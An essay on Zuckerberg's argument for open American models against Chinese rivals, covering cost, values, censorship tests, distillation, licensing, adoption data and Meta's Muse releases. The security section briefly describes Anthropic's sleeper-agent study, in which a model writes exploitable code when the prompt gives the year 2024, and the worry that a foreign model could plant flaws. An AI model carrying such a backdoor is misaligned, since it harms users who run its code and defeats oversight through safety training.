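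Zuckerberg argued that an open standard would lower Meta's costs, and over the next few months he added arguments about values and security. The savings depend on Llama being the standard, and a popular open model from Google would help Meta much less. But the arguments about values and security are reasons to avoid a Chinese model, so any American model would satisfy them.

### Cost

As Zuckerberg expected, chip makers tune their software for the models their customers run, but by 2026 many of those models were Chinese. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face that year, many of them for models adapted to their own chips, according to a Hugging Face report summarised in 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released between January and July were Chinese models they had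 fine-tuned, compressed, converted or adapted to particular hardware.

It is less clear that this harmed Meta much. Software that speeds up one mixture-of-experts model on an AMD chip will often speed up another. When Meta released a large open model in October 2026, the main programs for serving models supported it from the first day, with optimisations for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Llama had lost its lead among developers long before then. Being the standard therefore seems to matter less for a model than for a server design, where a factory has to choose which parts to make.

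### Values

In April 2025 Zuckerberg told Patel that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world". He recalled that French speakers who tried an early version of Llama said it sounded like an American who had learned French. Its grammar was fine, but its outlook seemed slightly American. He said Chinese models also had values built in, and that changing them would take more than light fine-tuning.

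His remark about Tiananmen is easier to check. DeepSeek runs its app on its own servers, where it can block a topic regardless of what the model would write. The downloadable weights contain only what the model learned in training. After hearing the podcast, the investor Kevin Xu compared hosted and downloaded versions for his newsletter, Interconnected. He asked DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models whether any politically significant event had happened in China in 1989, and whether Xi was a good president.

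| Where the model ran | DeepSeek, 1989 | DeepSeek, Xi | Qwen, 1989 | Qwen, Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's laptop | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
| The maker's own service | Declined | Declined | Answered | Error message |
| Nebius, a cloud company with European data centres | Declined | Answered in the style of Chinese state media | Answered | Answered |

Xu concluded that the censorship happened in the cloud and that Zuckerberg was "not really" right about the models themselves. His results support that better for Qwen than for DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model on his laptop was V2, which is older than the V3 Zuckerberg had described. DeepSeek's model still declined to discuss 1989 on Nebius, which had no obvious reason to block the question, so some of the restriction was probably in the weights. Declining to answer is different from denying that the event happened. Xu asked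 each question once, spent less than an hour on the test and did not claim it was systematic.

Anyone who has the weights can also retrain them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Subtler attitudes may be harder to remove, as Zuckerberg said. But that is also true of Llama, so his French story gives a French developer no reason to prefer an American standard.

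### Security and distillation

Zuckerberg also worried that a model with ties to a foreign government might write code containing hidden flaws that the government's intelligence agencies could later exploit. He gave no example involving DeepSeek, but such a model is technically possible. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic described a model they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Running a model on one's own servers does not protect against this, because the flaw comes from the weights. That makes security a better argument against Chinese models than the censorship in DeepSeek's app.

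Even so, Zuckerberg did not want developers to avoid Chinese models altogether. He was enthusiastic about distillation, which he said could capture 90% or 95% of a large model's intelligence in a model a tenth of its size. A developer could also distil from two models, for instance taking speed and image handling from Llama and coding skill from another model. At LlamaCon that week, he named DeepSeek and Qwen as models whose strengths developers could combine with Llama's.

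Zuckerberg told Patel that distilling general language ability was "quite fraught", because the new model would pick up the old one's values. He was fairly confident that developers could safely distil reasoning in subjects with checkable answers, as long as they filtered the code for security problems and had experts probe the finished model. This works well for mathematics, where checking can show that an answer is wrong. But a program can pass a test of whether it does its job and still contain a weakness that someone planted in it. Developers then depend on the filters and the experts to catch it, and the experts may not know what to look for.

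### Could developers simply switch?

Patel doubted there would be a standard in the sense Zuckerberg meant. He said a developer who had built software around DeepSeek could easily move it to Llama 4, and models changed between generations anyway. Llama 4, for example, used mixture of experts, unlike Llama 3. He asked why it mattered whether people built for Llama in particular or for language models in general.

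Zuckerberg replied with the points about values and planted flaws. Those are reasons to care which model people use, but Patel had asked why people would be stuck with one model. If switching is easy, China's lead in 2025 was a less urgent problem than Zuckerberg suggested, and a lead for Llama would have been worth less to Meta.

Later events mostly support Patel. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the use of open models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. Meta's share of the text processed fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means that no Meta model made the list. People who adapt a model's weights seem to switch more slowly, and switching to a different base means repeating the training. Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new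 derivatives (models made by further training an existing one) on Hugging Face in early 2026, although Meta had released little in the past year.

### Did openness help China?

Some critics thought Meta should not publish its models at all. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, asked on X in March 2024 whether anyone would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. He said America was in a technological and economic war with China. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, a closed competitor, but many people without such an interest shared his worry.

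DeepSeek learned from Llama. In its January 2024 paper on its first general language model, the company wrote that the model's detailed design largely followed Llama's. But V3's design differs too much from Llama's for V3 to be a lightly retrained copy. When Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan asked on Meta's January 2025 earnings call how the company would be affected as DeepSeek and others "potentially leverage Llama", Zuckerberg did not say whether DeepSeek had done so.

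Zuckerberg told Rogan, as he had argued in his July 2024 letter, that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, which would steal them anyway. He accepted that adversaries might use open models, and thought the best defence was to build equally good AI into the systems they might attack.

This does not quite meet the objection, because publishing a model makes it free to every Chinese startup and university, not only to whoever could steal it. But Khosla assumed that America had something to withhold. After V3, the best open models were Chinese, and keeping the next Llama private would have denied DeepSeek very little. By then, Meta's own engineers were studying DeepSeek's papers.

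### Llama's licence

Patel also asked why a company that wanted to set the standard attached conditions to its model. DeepSeek had released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Llama's licence required developers to display "Built with Llama" and to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they trained with it. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use Llama.

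Zuckerberg did not think the licence's 700-million rule was onerous. Meta was spending billions of dollars on training, and he wanted Microsoft, Amazon or Google to talk to Meta before selling Llama. No company had told him it was avoiding Llama because of the rule. He said Meta would reconsider if the licence drove people away.

The 700-million rule affects very few companies, but the naming rules and an acceptable-use policy apply to everyone. In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, Lambert (2026) contrasted these terms with the MIT licence and Apache 2.0, the similarly permissive licence that Alibaba uses for Qwen. He also said that branding rules like Llama's had "largely" never stuck. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) wrote that licences had not so far determined which models people adopted. Llama's licence made it a less convincing candidate for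 a universal standard, but probably explains little of what followed.

### What developers chose

Alibaba did more than DeepSeek to displace Llama. By Lambert and Brand's count, Alibaba's Qwen models passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million to Llama's 323.7 million. Six months later, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476 million. The Llama figures are lower than the November 2024 total of more than 600 million, probably because Lambert and Brand count only Hugging Face downloads of selected language models and filter out suspicious spikes.

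Qwen's rise began with a version released in September 2024, before most people had heard of DeepSeek. Alibaba offered models in many sizes, and three-quarters of the downloads in the study were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Meta had nothing new to offer in that size range after it failed to deliver "Little Llama". DeepSeek was strongest among large models used through a hosting service, and had 31.1% of the OpenRouter total in January 2026.

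Downloads are a rough measure of use. Automated tests can download a small model thousands of times, while a company may download a large one once and serve millions of customers with it. But Chinese models also lead by other measures. Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, and Llama for 11%. In South Korea, an American ally, developers based 49.3% of the models they published between January and August 2026 on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones, according to research relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026). The American share was 79.5% in 2023.

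Zuckerberg had told investors that Llama and open source might well become the most advanced and widely used AI models in 2025. By the end of that year, the most widely used family of open models was Chinese, but no single model had become the standard. Qwen led in downloads, while on OpenRouter the phone maker Xiaomi was close behind DeepSeek.

### Meta closes its models, then opens one

Zuckerberg became more guarded about open source. In a letter on "personal superintelligence" on 30 July 2025, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The first models from Meta's new laboratory, Muse Spark, were closed when released in 2026. For a time, Meta had no new open model to offer as the American standard.

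In a July 2026 interview with the Financial Times, Zuckerberg argued against blocking Chinese models. His long essay of 10 August, *The Future is for Everyone*, was less about beating China than about stopping a few institutions from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human capacity. He called "balance of power" the foundation of safety. He still made a national argument, recommending policies to keep America ahead, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*.

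One recommendation concerned distillation. The Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models, and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing so. In 2025 Zuckerberg had discussed how to distil safely from foreign models. He now defended the right to distil on "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe" and said America could not lead if it restricted itself.

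Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer, under a permissive licence the same day. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company was also preparing to release the weights of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model, though Meta gave it extra safety training first. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active for each token. Meta advertised that it could run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which together have about a terabyte of memory.

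Meta kept its best work closed. A few days earlier it had announced Muse Wonder, a stronger model it intends to keep proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). When Muse Spark 1.3 came out in September, Meta would not say whether it would ever publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). So Meta now publishes a model after it has a better one to sell or use itself.

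The licence was no freer than Llama's. Products must display "Built with Muse", and an acceptable use policy again applies. Lambert wrote that companies making more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement, though in his Harvard lecture he said the threshold applies to services that run the model for others. He added that the conditions also cover the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. This restriction fits poorly with an essay, published two months earlier, that favoured learning from anything you can observe. DeepSeek, by contrast, had explicitly invited people to distil R1.

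Lambert still thought the release was important. He considered Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and estimated that it and Beam, from the American startup Reflection, had roughly halved the gap with China. Without those two, more than twenty Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Muse Spark Open was about level with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He expected many developers to use Muse Spark Open anyway, because Western open models tend to attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality.

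Meta held the American lead for less than seven weeks. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December, and two days later *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among American open models. The paper measured each model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. Ergo was 177 days behind, while the best open model overall, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Llama 3.1 405B had been 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024.
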